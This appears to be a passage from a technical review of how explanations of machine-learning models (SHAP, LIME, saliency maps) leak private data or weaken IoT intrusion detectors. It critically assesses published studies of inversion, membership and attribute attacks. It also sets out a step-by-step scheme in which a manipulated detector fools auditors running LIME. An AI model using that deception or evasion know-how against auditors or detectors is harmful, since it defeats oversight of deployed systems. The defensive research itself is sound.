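The random record is a weak baseline, because an attacker with no explanation would do better to guess the middle value of each feature every time. The average error of that strategy is at least half that of a random draw, or about 9.7% here. The SHAP attack's error is below even that limit. The attacks on DeepLIFT and LIME may be no better than guessing the middle value, although Luo and colleagues designed their method for Shapley values and expect it to need changes for the other two.

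The other attacker knows nothing about typical records and sends random ones. To recover a victim's temperature, this attacker takes the random records whose SHAP value for temperature is close to the victim's and averages their temperatures. If those temperatures span more than 40% of the possible range, the attacker makes no estimate. The method treats the model as a sum of separate curves, one for each feature, which is only an approximation for most models.

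One of the six datasets comes from machines and has 76,000 records with 170 features each. The model predicts whether a truck's component failure involves its air-pressure system. The next table gives the share of features that the attacker without similar data could estimate, for the truck data and for credit-card records.

| Target model | Trucks, 100 requests | Trucks, 1,600 requests | Credit cards, 100 requests | Credit cards, 1,600 requests |
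|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 78% | Over 99% | 59% | 80% |
| Support-vector machine | 90% | 96% | 56% | 96% |
| Random forest | 31% | 49% | 45% | 59% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 29% | 38% | 47% | 75% |

Luo and colleagues call this share the success rate, but it counts every estimate the attacker made, whether or not it was right. They report that with 100 requests, the attacker could estimate at least 30% of the features, with an average error of 14%. On a thermostat with a range of 10 to 30 °C, that error would be almost 3 degrees. Such an estimate might distinguish a heated home from an unheated one, but it is much less precise than the exact recovery possible with a linear model.

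Ensembles of trees were harder to attack than neural networks because their output changes in many small steps. A single small tree on a gateway would leak less detail about the readings. If the tree checks only whether the temperature is below 19 °C, its explanation is the same for 12 °C and 18 °C.

Features that strongly affected the output were easier to recover. In an artificial dataset with three meaningful features and nine random ones, the errors were 4% to 6% for the meaningful features and 12% to 13% for the others. Luo and colleagues explain this with a formula for the information, in bits, that a SHAP value carries about its reading:

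$$I(x_i;s_i)=\tfrac12\log_2\frac{\sigma_{s}^2}{\sigma_{\epsilon}^2}.$$

Here σ_s is the standard deviation of the SHAP value across records, and σ_ε is the standard deviation of its random sampling error. The formula assumes that both the value and the error are normally distributed. If σ_s is four times σ_ε, the SHAP value carries two bits of information, enough to place the reading in one of four equally likely ranges. The information falls to zero only when the SHAP value is entirely sampling error, which would also make it useless as an explanation.

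Sampling error gave little protection in practice. Google's service used at most 50 orderings of the features for each explanation, and the attacks still worked.

These results have two weaknesses. The 2022 version of the paper justified the attack with a theorem, which Luo and colleagues withdrew after finding an error in the proof. The revised version relies instead on the observation that no two records in the experiments had the same SHAP values. Luo and colleagues also compare the attacks only with guessing, not with an attacker who sees the model's output but no explanation, so it is unknown how much the explanation reveals beyond the output. A single output score probably reveals little about any one of 170 features, but the heating controller has only two inputs, and the exact heating level already reveals both readings.

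### Saliency maps and camera images

A camera's readings are pixels, and a saliency map keeps their positions, so it can show where a person stood and their rough shape. In *Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used such maps to reconstruct the original images. They describe this as a risk to active users, whose data the model is currently processing.

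The attacker needs query access to the target model and a separate collection of images to train a reconstruction network, which turns a prediction and its saliency map back into the original image. The attacker then applies the network to a stranger's prediction and map. Oksuz and colleagues report that a U-Net worked best. This network has shortcuts that carry the map's layout directly to the layers that produce the image. A design that flattened the map into a list of numbers lost part of that layout and produced worse images.

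Zhao and colleagues compared reconstructions that used explanation maps with reconstructions from predictions alone, so their evidence on how much the explanations add to the leakage is better than Luo's. The maps improved the reconstructions on several measures, including the average squared error of the pixels and *structural similarity*, which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. The improvement was greater when the service returned a separate map for each possible class. A doorbell camera that explained why it detected a person and why it did not detect a parcel or a dog would give an attacker more information for reconstructing the image than one that explained only why it detected a person.

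The attack can work even if the camera service returns no explanations. Zhao and colleagues trained a substitute model to produce explanation maps and found that these also improved the reconstructions.

Similarity scores measure the harm imperfectly. Oksuz and colleagues point out that a blurred face may still be recognisable, and that a high score may come from an accurately reconstructed background. The second problem could be severe for a fixed camera, because the same wall and doorstep appear in every frame and an attacker could learn them from a single photograph. A fair test would measure how well the attacker could recognise the visitor.

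### Attributes that the model never received

In *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations*, Duddu and Boutet (2022) asked whether an explanation reveals a person's race or sex. The attacker trains a classifier on explanations of people whose race and sex are known, then applies it to the victim's explanation. In the simpler version, race and sex are among the inputs to the model being explained, so the explanation contains a number for each. The table gives results for the explanation method Integrated Gradients. Recall is the share of people with the attribute whom the attacker identifies, and precision is the share of the attacker's positive answers that are right.

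| Dataset | Race: recall | Race: precision | Sex: recall | Sex: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 98% | 95% | 95% | 87% |
| COMPAS | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Credit | 95% | 69% | 94% | 61% |
| Law school | 93% | 92% | 57% | 55% |

The COMPAS result is a nearly complete leak, but the credit result for sex may not be a leak at all. An attacker who always answered "yes" would have a recall of 100% and a precision equal to the share of people with the attribute. If that share was about 60% in the credit data, the attack did little better than always answering "yes". The attack's success also depended on the explanation method. On the law-school data, switching to GradientSHAP, a gradient-based way to approximate SHAP values, raised precision for sex from 55% to 95% and recall from 57% to 93%.

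In the other version, the model never receives the attribute in training or in use. According to Oksuz and colleagues, the explanations still revealed the attribute through correlated features, and did so better than the model's predictions. Using the predictions as well didn't consistently help the attacker and sometimes made the results worse.

Connected devices offer many such correlations. A fall detector might not use its wearer's age as an input, but the SHAP values for walking speed and time spent sitting could indicate it. A ventilation controller without a motion sensor might reveal occupancy through the SHAP value for carbon dioxide, which rises when people are in the room. These examples are extrapolated from the experiments on tabular data. An attacker would also need explanations from people whose age or whereabouts they already knew. These may be easy to collect for occupancy,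 because the attacker can use their own home, but harder to collect for age.

### How sensitive a stored report is

An explanation can't contain more information about a reading than the reading itself, because the explainer computes the explanation from the reading. How much it reveals depends on the model. With a linear model and exact SHAP values, the explanation is equivalent to the reading for every feature the model uses. With a neural network, an attacker can expect a good estimate of the important features and a poor one of the rest. With a small decision tree, the attacker learns a range that contains the reading.

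Sensors produce a series of readings, which probably makes reports more revealing than these single-record results suggest. If a room stays at one temperature for 16 reports, averaging them cuts independent sampling error to a quarter. If a model takes the last 24 hourly readings, its explanation would contain 24 SHAP values, one for each hour, so one report could outline a whole day. Researchers have measured little of this. The four inversion studies that Oksuz and colleagues found, in a search that ran to August 2026, all used tables or images. Luo's experiment used truck records, the closest of the four to data from connected devices, but treated each record separately.

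In one respect an explanation may be more dangerous than the raw reading, because people handle it less carefully. Luo and colleagues observe that companies treat customers' inputs as highly sensitive but may send explanations to outside firms for analysis, and that customers may post their explanations on social media. They argue that the right to have personal data erased should extend to explanations. If the maker of the ventilation controller deleted temperature readings after a month but kept the explanation log for five years, anyone with the log and their own controller could still work out the temperatures.

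## What do explanations of smart-home energy models give away?

Explanations of a home's energy forecast could reveal when the residents cook, watch television, sleep or go out. How much of this an attacker could learn is still unknown. Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2025) made the most direct attempt to measure it in *Privacy-Preserving Explainable AIoT Application via SHAP Entropy Regularization*. They designed five tests for leakage and a defence, and tried them on recordings from real houses. The defence changed the explanations, but the tests can't show whether an attacker would have learned less from the new ones.

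### Forecasting the consumption of three houses

The recordings come from REFIT, a public collection of electricity measurements taken in 20 British households between 2013 and 2015. In each house, a clamp measured the total power, and nine meters each measured one appliance, such as the kettle, the television or the washing machine. The meters took a reading every 6 to 8 seconds, giving several million readings per house.

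Sharma and colleagues reduced the readings from three of the houses to hourly averages. This hides the minute at which something happened, but not the hour. A 3-kilowatt kettle that boils for three minutes still adds 150 watts to the average for that hour.

Each house had its own model, which was trained to forecast the house's total consumption from the appliance readings. The model was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a neural network that reads a series one step at a time and keeps a memory of earlier steps. The first 80% of the hours served as training data and the rest as test data. In House 1, the training data ran from October 2013 to early March 2015 (12,248 hours) and the test data from then until July 2015 (3,063 hours). SHAP values showed how much each appliance contributed to a forecast.

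The assumed attacker sees SHAP values for some forecasts, perhaps on a dashboard or through a vendor's interface, and knows roughly how households use their appliances. The attacker does not have the model's parameters or training data, but may want to find out whether a household's data was used to train the model, which habits were common in the training data, or which training records the model memorised.

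### How a routine shows up in the attributions

Sharma and colleagues plotted the ordinary model's SHAP values by appliance and hour, and found that the kettle, fridge-freezer and television had strong attributions that recurred in the evening. They warn that such patterns could expose when people are at home, cooking or asleep.

In an invented week of reports, the kettle has a SHAP value of +140 watts at 6 p.m. from Monday to Thursday, and the television has +90 watts from 7 to 11 p.m. on the same days. On Friday, both values are slightly negative all evening, which means both appliances used less than their average. Someone who read the reports would conclude that the residents usually come home at about six and were out on Friday. The fridge-freezer's values reveal much less, because it runs whether or not anyone is home.

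Other smart-home explanations describe routines more openly. Activity-recognition systems infer from sensors what a resident is doing, such as cooking or taking medicine. According to *Leveraging Large Language Models for Explainable Activity Recognition in Smart Homes* (2025), existing explainers for these systems build a sentence from the sensor events that mattered most to the decision. Such a sentence might say that the resident was cooking because the stove was on and someone was moving in the kitchen, so anyone who reads it can learn the routine without an attack. *Explainable Human Activity Recognition* (2026), a review that also covers wearable sensors, describes explanations given as sentences and as visual reconstructions.

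The total power reading can also reveal routines, without any explanation. *Non-intrusive appliance state detection in unseen homes using classical machine learning* (2026) trains models on REFIT to detect, from the total alone, whether an appliance is on in homes outside the training data. An attacker who already had a household's total power readings could use the same approach, so explanations would help that attacker only if they improved on its results.

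### Five tests on SHAP values

The first test looks at how concentrated an explanation is. It ignores the signs of the SHAP values, converts the values into shares p₁ to p_d that add up to 1, and calculates their entropy:

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{d}p_i\ln p_i.$$

Suppose a forecast depends on four appliances, and the kettle has a share of 0.85 while the other three have 0.05 each. The kettle adds 0.14 to the entropy and each of the others adds 0.15, for a total of 0.59 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If all four shares were 0.25, the entropy would be 1.39, the maximum for four shares. Sharma and colleagues treat low entropy as a sign that the model may have memorised the record.

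The other four tests compare the explanation of a target record with the explanation of a known training record:

- **Similarity** is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of SHAP values. It is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if they have no direction in common.
- **Divergence** measures how different the two sets of shares are. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical shares. For the two examples above, it is 0.20 out of a possible 0.69.
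- **Rank correlation** compares the order of the features, from most to least important, and penalises large changes of rank more heavily. It uses Spearman's coefficient.
- **Rank consistency** uses Kendall's tau, which counts the pairs of features that both explanations put in the same order.

If one explanation ranks the kettle first and the television second, and another swaps them but agrees on the other two appliances, Spearman's coefficient is 0.8. Five of the six pairs of appliances are in the same order and one is not, so Kendall's tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67.

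In each of these four tests, a close match counts as evidence that the target record was also in the training data. Sharma and colleagues therefore consider a model more private if its explanations have higher entropy and divergence, and lower similarity, rank correlation and rank consistency.

### A penalty for concentrated explanations

The defence trains the model to spread its attributions. Ordinary training minimises the forecasting error, and the defence adds a penalty:

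$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{mse}}+\lambda\,(\alpha-H)^2.$$

L_mse is the mean squared forecasting error, H is the average entropy of the explanations in a batch of training records, α is the target entropy, and λ is the weight of the penalty. With a target of 1.39, the kettle-dominated explanation's entropy is 0.80 too low, which adds 0.64λ to the loss, while the evenly spread explanation adds almost nothing.

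Because H is an average over the batch, some explanations can stay concentrated if others are spread more evenly. The toaster and the oven's extractor fan still had low entropy with the defence in place.

The table compares this regularised model with an ordinary LSTM and with one trained under differential privacy. The arrows show which direction Sharma and colleagues count as better, and the last column gives the mean absolute forecasting error.

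| House and model | Entropy ↑ | Similarity ↓ | Divergence ↑ | Rank correlation ↓ | Rank consistency ↓ | Error ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, regularised | 6.03 | 0.175 | 0.679 | 0.241 | 0.163 | 0.138 |
| 1, ordinary | 5.99 | 0.234 | 0.644 | 0.289 | 0.201 | 0.124 |
| 1, differentially private | 5.27 | 0.115 | 0.527 | 0.336 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| 2, regularised | 6.22 | 0.006 | 0.398 | 0.584 | 0.437 | 0.126 |
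| 2, ordinary | 5.34 | 0.013 | 0.325 | 0.724 | 0.564 | 0.113 |
| 2, differentially private | 4.41 | 0.006 | 0.270 | 0.744 | 0.691 | 0.123 |
| 3, regularised | 6.60 | 0.057 | 0.417 | 0.399 | 0.290 | 0.153 |
| 3, ordinary | 6.58 | 0.057 | 0.432 | 0.479 | 0.347 | 0.180 |
| 3, differentially private | 5.57 | 0.190 | 0.370 | 0.716 | 0.606 | 0.136 |

The clearest pattern is that the regularised model has the lowest value in every house on both rank tests. The defence directly targets entropy, but its effect on entropy varies much more between houses. In House 2, entropy was 0.88 higher than with the ordinary model, which is equivalent to spreading the explanation evenly over 2.4 times as many numbers. The equivalent count rose by only 4% in House 1 and 2% in House 3.

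These entropies are also too high for nine appliances, whose shares can't have an entropy above 2.20 with natural logarithms. Each explanation must cover many more numbers, presumably one for each appliance in each hour of the input. An entropy of 6.60 requires at least 735 numbers, or about 82 hours of readings from nine appliances. The study doesn't state how many hours the input covers.

Sharma and colleagues' table contradicts their text. They write that their model did best on every privacy measure except similarity in House 1, but in House 3 the ordinary model has the higher divergence. They also write that differential privacy slightly raised entropy compared with the ordinary model, but in the table it lowered entropy in all three houses. The entropy claim refers to a chart of entropy by appliance, which they may have calculated differently, but they don't explain the discrepancy.

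The third contradiction concerns accuracy. The introduction says the regularised model consistently forecast better than both alternatives, but its error was about 11% higher than the ordinary model's in Houses 1 and 2, and 15% lower in House 3. The differentially private model forecast better than the regularised one in Houses 2 and 3. Its error in House 3 was the lowest of any model, which is surprising because the noise in private training usually reduces accuracy. Differences of this size might come from chance variation between training runs, and the table gives only one value for each model. The study also omits the private model's ε, so readers can't tell how much protection that model offered.

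### Why the tests don't measure an attack

Sharma and colleagues don't report how often an attacker guesses correctly in any of the five tests. In the similarity test, the attacker is supposed to guess that a record was in the training data if its explanation closely resembles those of training records. But they compare test records with training records, and none of the test records were in the training data, so every such guess would be wrong.

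Judging the attack also requires knowing how similar the training records' explanations are to one another. Suppose that figure is 0.23 in House 1, the same as for the test records with the ordinary model. The attacker then couldn't tell the two groups apart. If the defence lowered only the test records' score, to 0.17, it would create a difference the attacker could use. The reported drop in similarity could therefore mean less leakage or more. In House 2, both figures are so close to zero that the difference between them hardly matters.

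Four of these tests need explanations of known training records, so the stated attacker, who has no training data, couldn't carry them out. Only the entropy test works with the victim's explanation alone.

Each house has its own model, so there is also no question about whose data trained it. House 2's model, for example, was trained and tested on House 2's records, so an attacker could at most work out which weeks were in the training data. Seasonal changes would complicate even that, because the training data cover at least one full winter while the test data run from late winter into early summer. Explanations may differ between the two periods because the residents live differently in June, whether or not the model has memorised anything.

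A household that cooks at the same time every day would produce similar explanations for days the model was trained on and days it had never seen. This is also a problem for the test that Sharma and colleagues suggest, in which an attacker can be confident that a record was in the training data if consumption between 6 and 9 p.m. has a rank correlation above 0.95 with the SHAP values.

Higher entropy doesn't necessarily hide a routine either. Suppose four appliances have shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the kettle has the largest share one evening and the television the next. The entropy is 1.28 both times, close to the maximum, yet anyone can see which appliance dominated each evening. The calculation also discards the sign and size of each SHAP value, which the attacker can still read in the report.

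The penalty may even increase leakage by changing what the model relies on. If the ordinary model ignores the toaster, the toaster's SHAP value reveals nothing. Training with the penalty could make the model give the toaster some weight, which would raise the entropy but could also let the inversion attacks described earlier estimate the toaster's consumption from the report.

Such a model also explains the house's energy use differently. If heating causes most of the evening peak, a useful explanation should focus on heating. The study's abstract says that the explanations remained faithful, but it reports no measurement of this.

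### What related studies add

Attackers may be able to find out whose data trained a forecasting model without using explanations. *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting* (Johansson, Olsson and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on LSTMs and a newer type of forecasting network, trained on electricity-load data and recordings of brain activity. The attacker saw only forecasts and the true values that followed. Detection was often perfect when the attacker tested a whole collection of records from one user. The models leaked more when they forecast further ahead and when fewer people had contributed training data.

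These results support the earlier suspicion that tests of single records understate the risk to a household. Where detection is already perfect, explanations can add little.

In *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems*, Gul and Homayounvala (2026) cite the work on smart homes and measure an attack on the SHAP values of a model that detects fraudulent payments. They took 2,000 explanations of training records and 2,000 of other records, and trained a classifier on 70% of them to tell the two groups apart. On the remaining 1,200, it was right 61.67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is close to a worst case, because they deliberately let the fraud model overfit and gave the attacker true membership labels. The comparison is also with chance, not with an attacker who saw only the fraud scores, so it doesn't show how much the explanations added.

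Another energy study, *HXAI* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026), measures how useful explanations remain after a defence. Its design keeps detailed SHAP values in the home and sends noisy summaries to the grid operator. The main experiments compare those summaries with the noise-free versions, and a high rank correlation counts as success because the operator needs to know which appliances drive demand. In the smart-home tests above, by contrast, a low rank correlation between different records counts as privacy. The formal guarantee in *HXAI* covers a change to one time step, so it is much weaker for a habit that recurs every evening and affects many time steps.

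*DriveDNA* (2026), a collection of driving recordings, warns that the internal representations a model learns from such data can identify people through their routines. Whether explanations of a driving model would also identify people is an open question.

### A test that could show leakage

REFIT has the ground truth needed to test whether explanations reveal routines, because its meters recorded when each appliance was running. An attacker could train a model on explanations from some houses, then use it to guess hour by hour whether the television was on in another. Attribute-inference attacks work in much the same way, and *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) used one to evaluate privacy technologies for explanations.

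The result would need to be compared with those of several attackers who don't see the SHAP values. If the television is on during 70% of evening hours, an attacker who always answers "on" is right 70% of the time. A second attacker could use the time of day and the forecast, and a third could add the household's total consumption. The marginal leakage is whatever the SHAP values add to the success of the strongest of these attackers. To test the defence, researchers should train the attacker on explanations from the defended model, as a real attacker could, and repeat the training several times.

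A membership test would need a different design, with one model trained on many households and the others held back. The two groups should cover the same months, and the attacker should judge whether each whole household was in the training data. REFIT is probably too small for this. With ten of its 20 houses held back, one false positive would mean a false-positive rate of 10%. Measuring a rate of 1% would take at least 100 held-back households.

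## What happens when an intrusion detector explains its alarms?

An explained alarm shows an analyst which traffic features to check, but an intruder who obtains the explanation learns which features the detector uses. The explanation can also mislead the analyst, sometimes because someone has falsified it. Several experiments on these problems used traffic from connected devices, so they are more relevant to the IoT than most of the work on leaks, but none involved a deployed detector.

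### Why analysts want reasons for an alarm

Many connected devices are too limited to run ordinary security software, so operators watch the network for signs of a hijacked device. Saied and Guirguis (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for botnet detection in internet of things*, give this as a reason for using machine learning to detect botnets, which are groups of hijacked devices under one controller. Munilla and Khammas (2026), in *Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems*, add that the controller can quickly change how a botnet behaves, which defeats detectors that look for fixed signatures.

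SHAP and LIME suit these detectors because the inputs are tables of named numbers, such as packet counts. The topic is probably popular with researchers partly because large labelled collections of IoT traffic are public. Security staff were also reluctant to accept unexplained models, which pushed the field towards explanations, according to *Explainable AI-based Intrusion Detection System for Industry 5.0* (Khan, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024).

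*SoK: Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications* (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2022) classifies 75 studies and gives the fullest account of what analysts gain from explanations. Analysts in security centres receive so many alerts that they suffer from "alert fatigue", yet contracts oblige some of them to review every one. Those analysts can use a model that ranks alerts and gives reasons, but not one that silently discards alerts.

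In one of Saied and Guirguis's examples, the detector classified a flow as malicious mainly because of its jitter, the variation in the gaps between packets. The other nine features in the LIME chart pointed towards harmless traffic. An analyst who saw this chart could check whether a weak wireless signal had caused the jitter.

There is little evidence that analysts work better with explanations. Nadeem and colleagues found user studies in only 14% of the literature they reviewed, and those studies had a median of eight participants. They also cite a simple tool that plotted errors and listed the main anomalies. Analysts took up to a full day to get used to it. Saied and Guirguis did not test their explanations on analysts, and neither did Munilla and Khammas.

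### What a published rule list discloses

Saied and Guirguis trained a random forest on N-BaIoT, a dataset of traffic from nine commercial devices, including doorbells, cameras and a thermostat, that researchers had infected with botnet software. The forest missed about four attacks in 222,372 test records and made no other errors. Saied and Guirguis then used a global surrogate to extract eight rules from the forest and published the rules.

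Each rule combines three conditions, each made up of a traffic statistic, the time window over which the detector calculates it, and a cut-off, usually given to three decimal places. The list also gives each rule's verdict, the verdict's probability and the number of records the rule covers. The largest rule covers 253,474 records and labels them harmless with a probability of 99.78%, while the least certain rule has a probability of 55.88%. The eight rules use only seven of the 115 features, so a reader learns which few statistics account for most decisions.

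The study doesn't report the rules' fidelity, but the printed figures allow an estimate. If each probability is the share of records that the rule labels correctly, the eight rules mislabel about 2.1% of the records they cover. This is more than a thousand times the forest's error rate on its test data. The rules therefore approximate the forest well, but they leave out what made it so accurate.

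The list also seems to contain two misprints. As printed, some traffic matches both a harmless and a malicious rule, and some matches no rule. Reversing one comparison in each of two rules would make all eight form a three-level decision tree. An administrator who copied the printed rules into a firewall would get contradictory classifications for some traffic.

These rules describe a research model, so they don't expose any particular home, but a vendor's printed list would reveal the same kind of detail about a working product. Nadeem and colleagues document how researchers have used explanations to copy security models and to strengthen evasion and poisoning attacks on detectors. Saied and Guirguis themselves warn that revealing important features creates vulnerabilities, and they leave how to balance interpretability and security to future work.

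A disclosed rule can help an intruder a lot or a little, depending on what the rule measures. A device that floods a target has to send a lot of traffic, so a rule based on volume limits the attack even when the intruder knows the rule. A rule based on an accidental property of the laboratory recordings gives no such protection once it is public.

### How small changes to the input reorder the reasons

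An analyst who relies on an explanation also needs to know how easily it changes. Munilla and Khammas tested this with DeepFool, an algorithm that looks for the smallest change to an input that alters a model's decision. For a linear model, the changed input is the nearest counterfactual by straight-line distance.

They ran SHAP and LIME on each record before and after the change and listed the ten most important features each time. Their overlap score is the share of features that appear in both lists:

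$$R=\frac{|F_{\text{before}}\cap F_{\text{after}}|}{10}.$$

The study used three datasets: N-BaIoT, BoT-IoT (which simulates devices such as a smart refrigerator) and Edge-IIoT (which covers more than ten types of device, many of them sensors). The last column of the table, which is not from the study, gives the average overlap between two lists of ten features picked at random.

| Dataset | Number of features | SHAP overlap | LIME overlap | Random lists |
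|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-IIoT | 63 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| N-BaIoT | 115 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| BoT-IoT | 19 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.53 |

On BoT-IoT, the two SHAP lists had less in common than two random lists would on average. Features that described connection states and addresses replaced others such as data rate and the number of inbound connections.

LIME's rankings were more stable on all three datasets, but a stable explanation can still be wrong. An explainer that listed the same ten features for every record would score a perfect 1 for stability. In another test, Munilla and Khammas added an irrelevant feature before training the model. After the DeepFool change, LIME ranked this feature at the top on BoT-IoT and gave it undue weight on the other two datasets, while SHAP was less affected. SHAP's top features also more often matched those DeepFool had changed, although a single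 match was enough to count.

The overlap scores warrant some caution. LIME's average score and confidence interval are the same on Edge-IIoT and BoT-IoT, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. The text gives 100 records per dataset, but the captions give 50. The study also doesn't identify which of its classifiers produced the scores.

A larger problem is that DeepFool is designed to change the prediction. It succeeded on at least 99% of the BoT-IoT inputs, 80% to 99% of the N-BaIoT inputs and about 85% of the Edge-IIoT inputs, depending on the classifier. If the detector classifies a flow as malicious and the altered flow as harmless, the explanation should change too, so a low overlap is not evidence that SHAP gave a false explanation.

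Munilla and Khammas write that the predicted class stayed the same in one Edge-IIoT example and that class changes were rare in that dataset, which is hard to reconcile with the success rate of about 85%. They had already calculated inputs that moved from the original record to the altered one in steps of a tenth. They could have settled the question by comparing explanations just before the decision changed, which would have held the prediction fixed.

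The study also doesn't describe any check that the altered inputs were feasible network traffic. Like the published extraction attacks, DeepFool sets feature values directly, and real packets can't produce every combination. N-BaIoT, for example, includes the same statistics for several time windows, so the packet count for the last minute can't be lower than the count for the last ten seconds. DeepFool doesn't enforce such constraints. It also needs the model's gradients, which an intruder may not have. The experiment shows how SHAP and LIME respond to altered feature values, but not that an intruder could cause the same shifts by sending packets.

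### How someone can falsify an explanation

Pachl, Langer and colleagues, in *A View on Vulnerabilites*, a survey of literature up to March 2024, separate attacks on explanations from attacks on predictions. In an attack on the explanation, someone alters the input x to x′ so that the model f gives much the same prediction while the explainer g gives a different explanation:

$$f(x')\approx f(x),\qquad g(f,x')\not\approx g(f,x).$$

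Suppose the hijacked camera in the invented house still triggers an alarm, but the explanation attributes it to packet sizes instead of the 60 destinations the camera contacted. The administrator remembers a recent firmware update, decides that it explains the packet sizes, and so dismisses a correct alarm and lifts the rate limit.

Conversely, an attacker can change the prediction while keeping the explanation similar. The detector then misses the attack, and nothing in the explanation looks unusual. Pachl and colleagues found many demonstrations of both kinds of attack on images, but few on time series such as sensor readings. Attacks on the explanation alone usually require the model's parameters and knowledge of the explainer, so Pachl and colleagues consider developers and malicious insiders the most likely attackers.

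Someone who controls the model can distort its explanations without altering any inputs. Both Pachl and colleagues and Munilla and Khammas describe research in which manipulated models kept their predictions but gave misleading explanations. LIME and model-agnostic SHAP run the model on artificial variants of an input, which often look unlike real data. In one method, the manipulated model contains a second classifier that recognises these variants and applies a harmless rule to them.

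For example, a vendor might sell a detector that never raises an alarm about traffic to one of its business partners. An auditor suspects this and runs LIME on a recorded flow:

1. LIME creates variants of the flow, some of them impossible, such as one with many packets but no data.
2. The second classifier recognises the variants as artificial, and the detector scores them by connection rate alone.
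3. LIME fits its linear model to these scores and reports that the connection rate matters and the destination doesn't.
4. Real traffic doesn't trigger the harmless rule, so the exemption for the partner still applies.

An auditor with enough real traffic could discover the exemption without an explainer by comparing flows that differ only in destination, but an auditor who has only the explanations cannot make this comparison. More realistic variants would also be harder for the second classifier to recognise.

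Pachl and colleagues list other ways to falsify explanations, including retraining the model, poisoning its training data and altering the explainer. They suggest digital signatures to show that an explanation is authentic. A signature would reveal whether someone had changed a report on its way to the dashboard, but it wouldn't help the auditor in this example, because the explanation is already misleading when the service signs it.

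### SHAP values as a sign of tampering

Defenders can also use the sensitivity of SHAP values to detect altered inputs. Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*, trained a neural network to detect attacks in CIC-IoT2023, a collection of traffic from 105 real devices. They then calculated SHAP values for unaltered records and trained an autoencoder on them. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it, and it does this badly for patterns unlike those it was trained on. The check flags a record as altered if

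$$\lVert z-\hat z\rVert_2^2>\tau,$$

where z is the record's list of SHAP values, ẑ is the reconstruction and τ is a threshold. Setting τ at the 99th percentile of the errors on unaltered validation records gave a value of 0.02.

The check depends on alterations leaving a visible pattern in the SHAP values. The time between packets ranked 33rd among 39 features in unaltered records and between second and fourth after the alterations.

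The table compares the SHAP check with an autoencoder that Sharma, Xue and colleagues trained to resist such alterations. FGSM alters an input in one step along the gradient, and PGD takes several smaller steps. Each row gives the number of errors among 10,000 records.

| Error | SHAP check | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered records flagged | 45 | 265 |
| FGSM alterations missed | 52 | 1,023 |
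| PGD alterations missed | 0 | 790 |
| DeepFool alterations missed | 96 | 3,351 |

Real traffic would contain far fewer altered flows than this test did. If 100 flows in 100,000 were altered with DeepFool, the check would find 99 of them but flag about 450 unaltered ones, so only 18% of its warnings would be right. The comparison model would give about 66 correct warnings and more than 2,600 false ones.

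The study leaves some doubt about what the check detects. According to the method description, the autoencoder learned only from the SHAP values of malicious records. An alteration that makes the detector classify malicious traffic as harmless would then produce unfamiliar SHAP values, but ordinary harmless traffic might do the same. The study doesn't report how many of the 10,000 unaltered test records were harmless, so the false-alarm rate on everyday traffic could be higher than 0.45%.

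The study's reporting is also inconsistent. The SHAP values for FGSM and DeepFool are identical for all 39 features, although the check missed different numbers of records for the two methods. The comparison model supposedly learned from altered records, but according to another passage, both models learned only from unaltered ones. Like the DeepFool experiment on explanations, the study doesn't describe any test of whether real packets could produce the altered records.

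Sharma, Xue and colleagues assume an attacker with full access to the detector's parameters, but all three attacks try to fool only the detector. They did not test an attacker who knows about the SHAP check and tries to fool both. Such an attacker might well succeed. Some attacks on images change a prediction while keeping its explanation similar, and doing the same here would remove the signal the check needs. Fooling both with feasible traffic would be harder than fooling one with freely chosen numbers, but experiments are needed to show how much harder.

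The check also requires ongoing computation, because the gateway would have to calculate SHAP values for every flow it checked, not just for those that raised alarms. Sharma, Xue and colleagues call their method suitable for devices with limited resources, but they ran it on a data-centre graphics processor and report no timings.

### What the defender gains for the disclosure

The defender can benefit from the tamper check without showing the explanation to anyone. If customers also receive the same SHAP values, an intruder can learn what normal patterns look like and may find it easier to imitate them. Randomising the released values could hide those patterns, but the check would still need the exact values.

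When people read an explanation, its level of detail determines how much it helps the administrator and how much it helps an intruder. If an alert shows that the camera contacted 60 destinations in a minute, the administrator learns something new about the camera. An intruder who controls the camera already knows the number and learns only that the detector counts destinations. This still helps the intruder, but an administrator who knew nothing about the cause would find it hard to judge the alarm.

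The cut-off is more useful to the intruder than to the administrator. An administrator can usually decide whether an alarm is false without knowing that the detector reacts at 40 destinations. The intruder can't get that number from the hijacked camera and would have to risk setting off alarms to find it. A counterfactual explanation reveals part of the same information.

A complete rule list reveals the most, and it mainly helps the designers and auditors who check the detector for faults. They need to see the cut-offs, but the list doesn't have to be published for them to do so. Publishing it would make sense if outside readers found faults that the vendor had missed, and the two apparent misprints in Saied and Guirguis's list suggest that they could. But nobody has measured how often this happens, or how much longer a detector stays effective when its rules are kept private.

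## Which changes to the model or its explanations reduce leakage?

Several changes reduce leakage, but none protects the training records, live readings and model all at once. Differentially private training gives the strongest guarantee, but it covers only the training records. Clipping, masking and adding noise to explanations involve smaller trade-offs and have sharply reduced measured leakage, but mostly in tests on images and against attackers who did not adapt to the defense. None of the experiments below used data from connected devices, so their relevance to the IoT is inferred.

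### Differentially private training

A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

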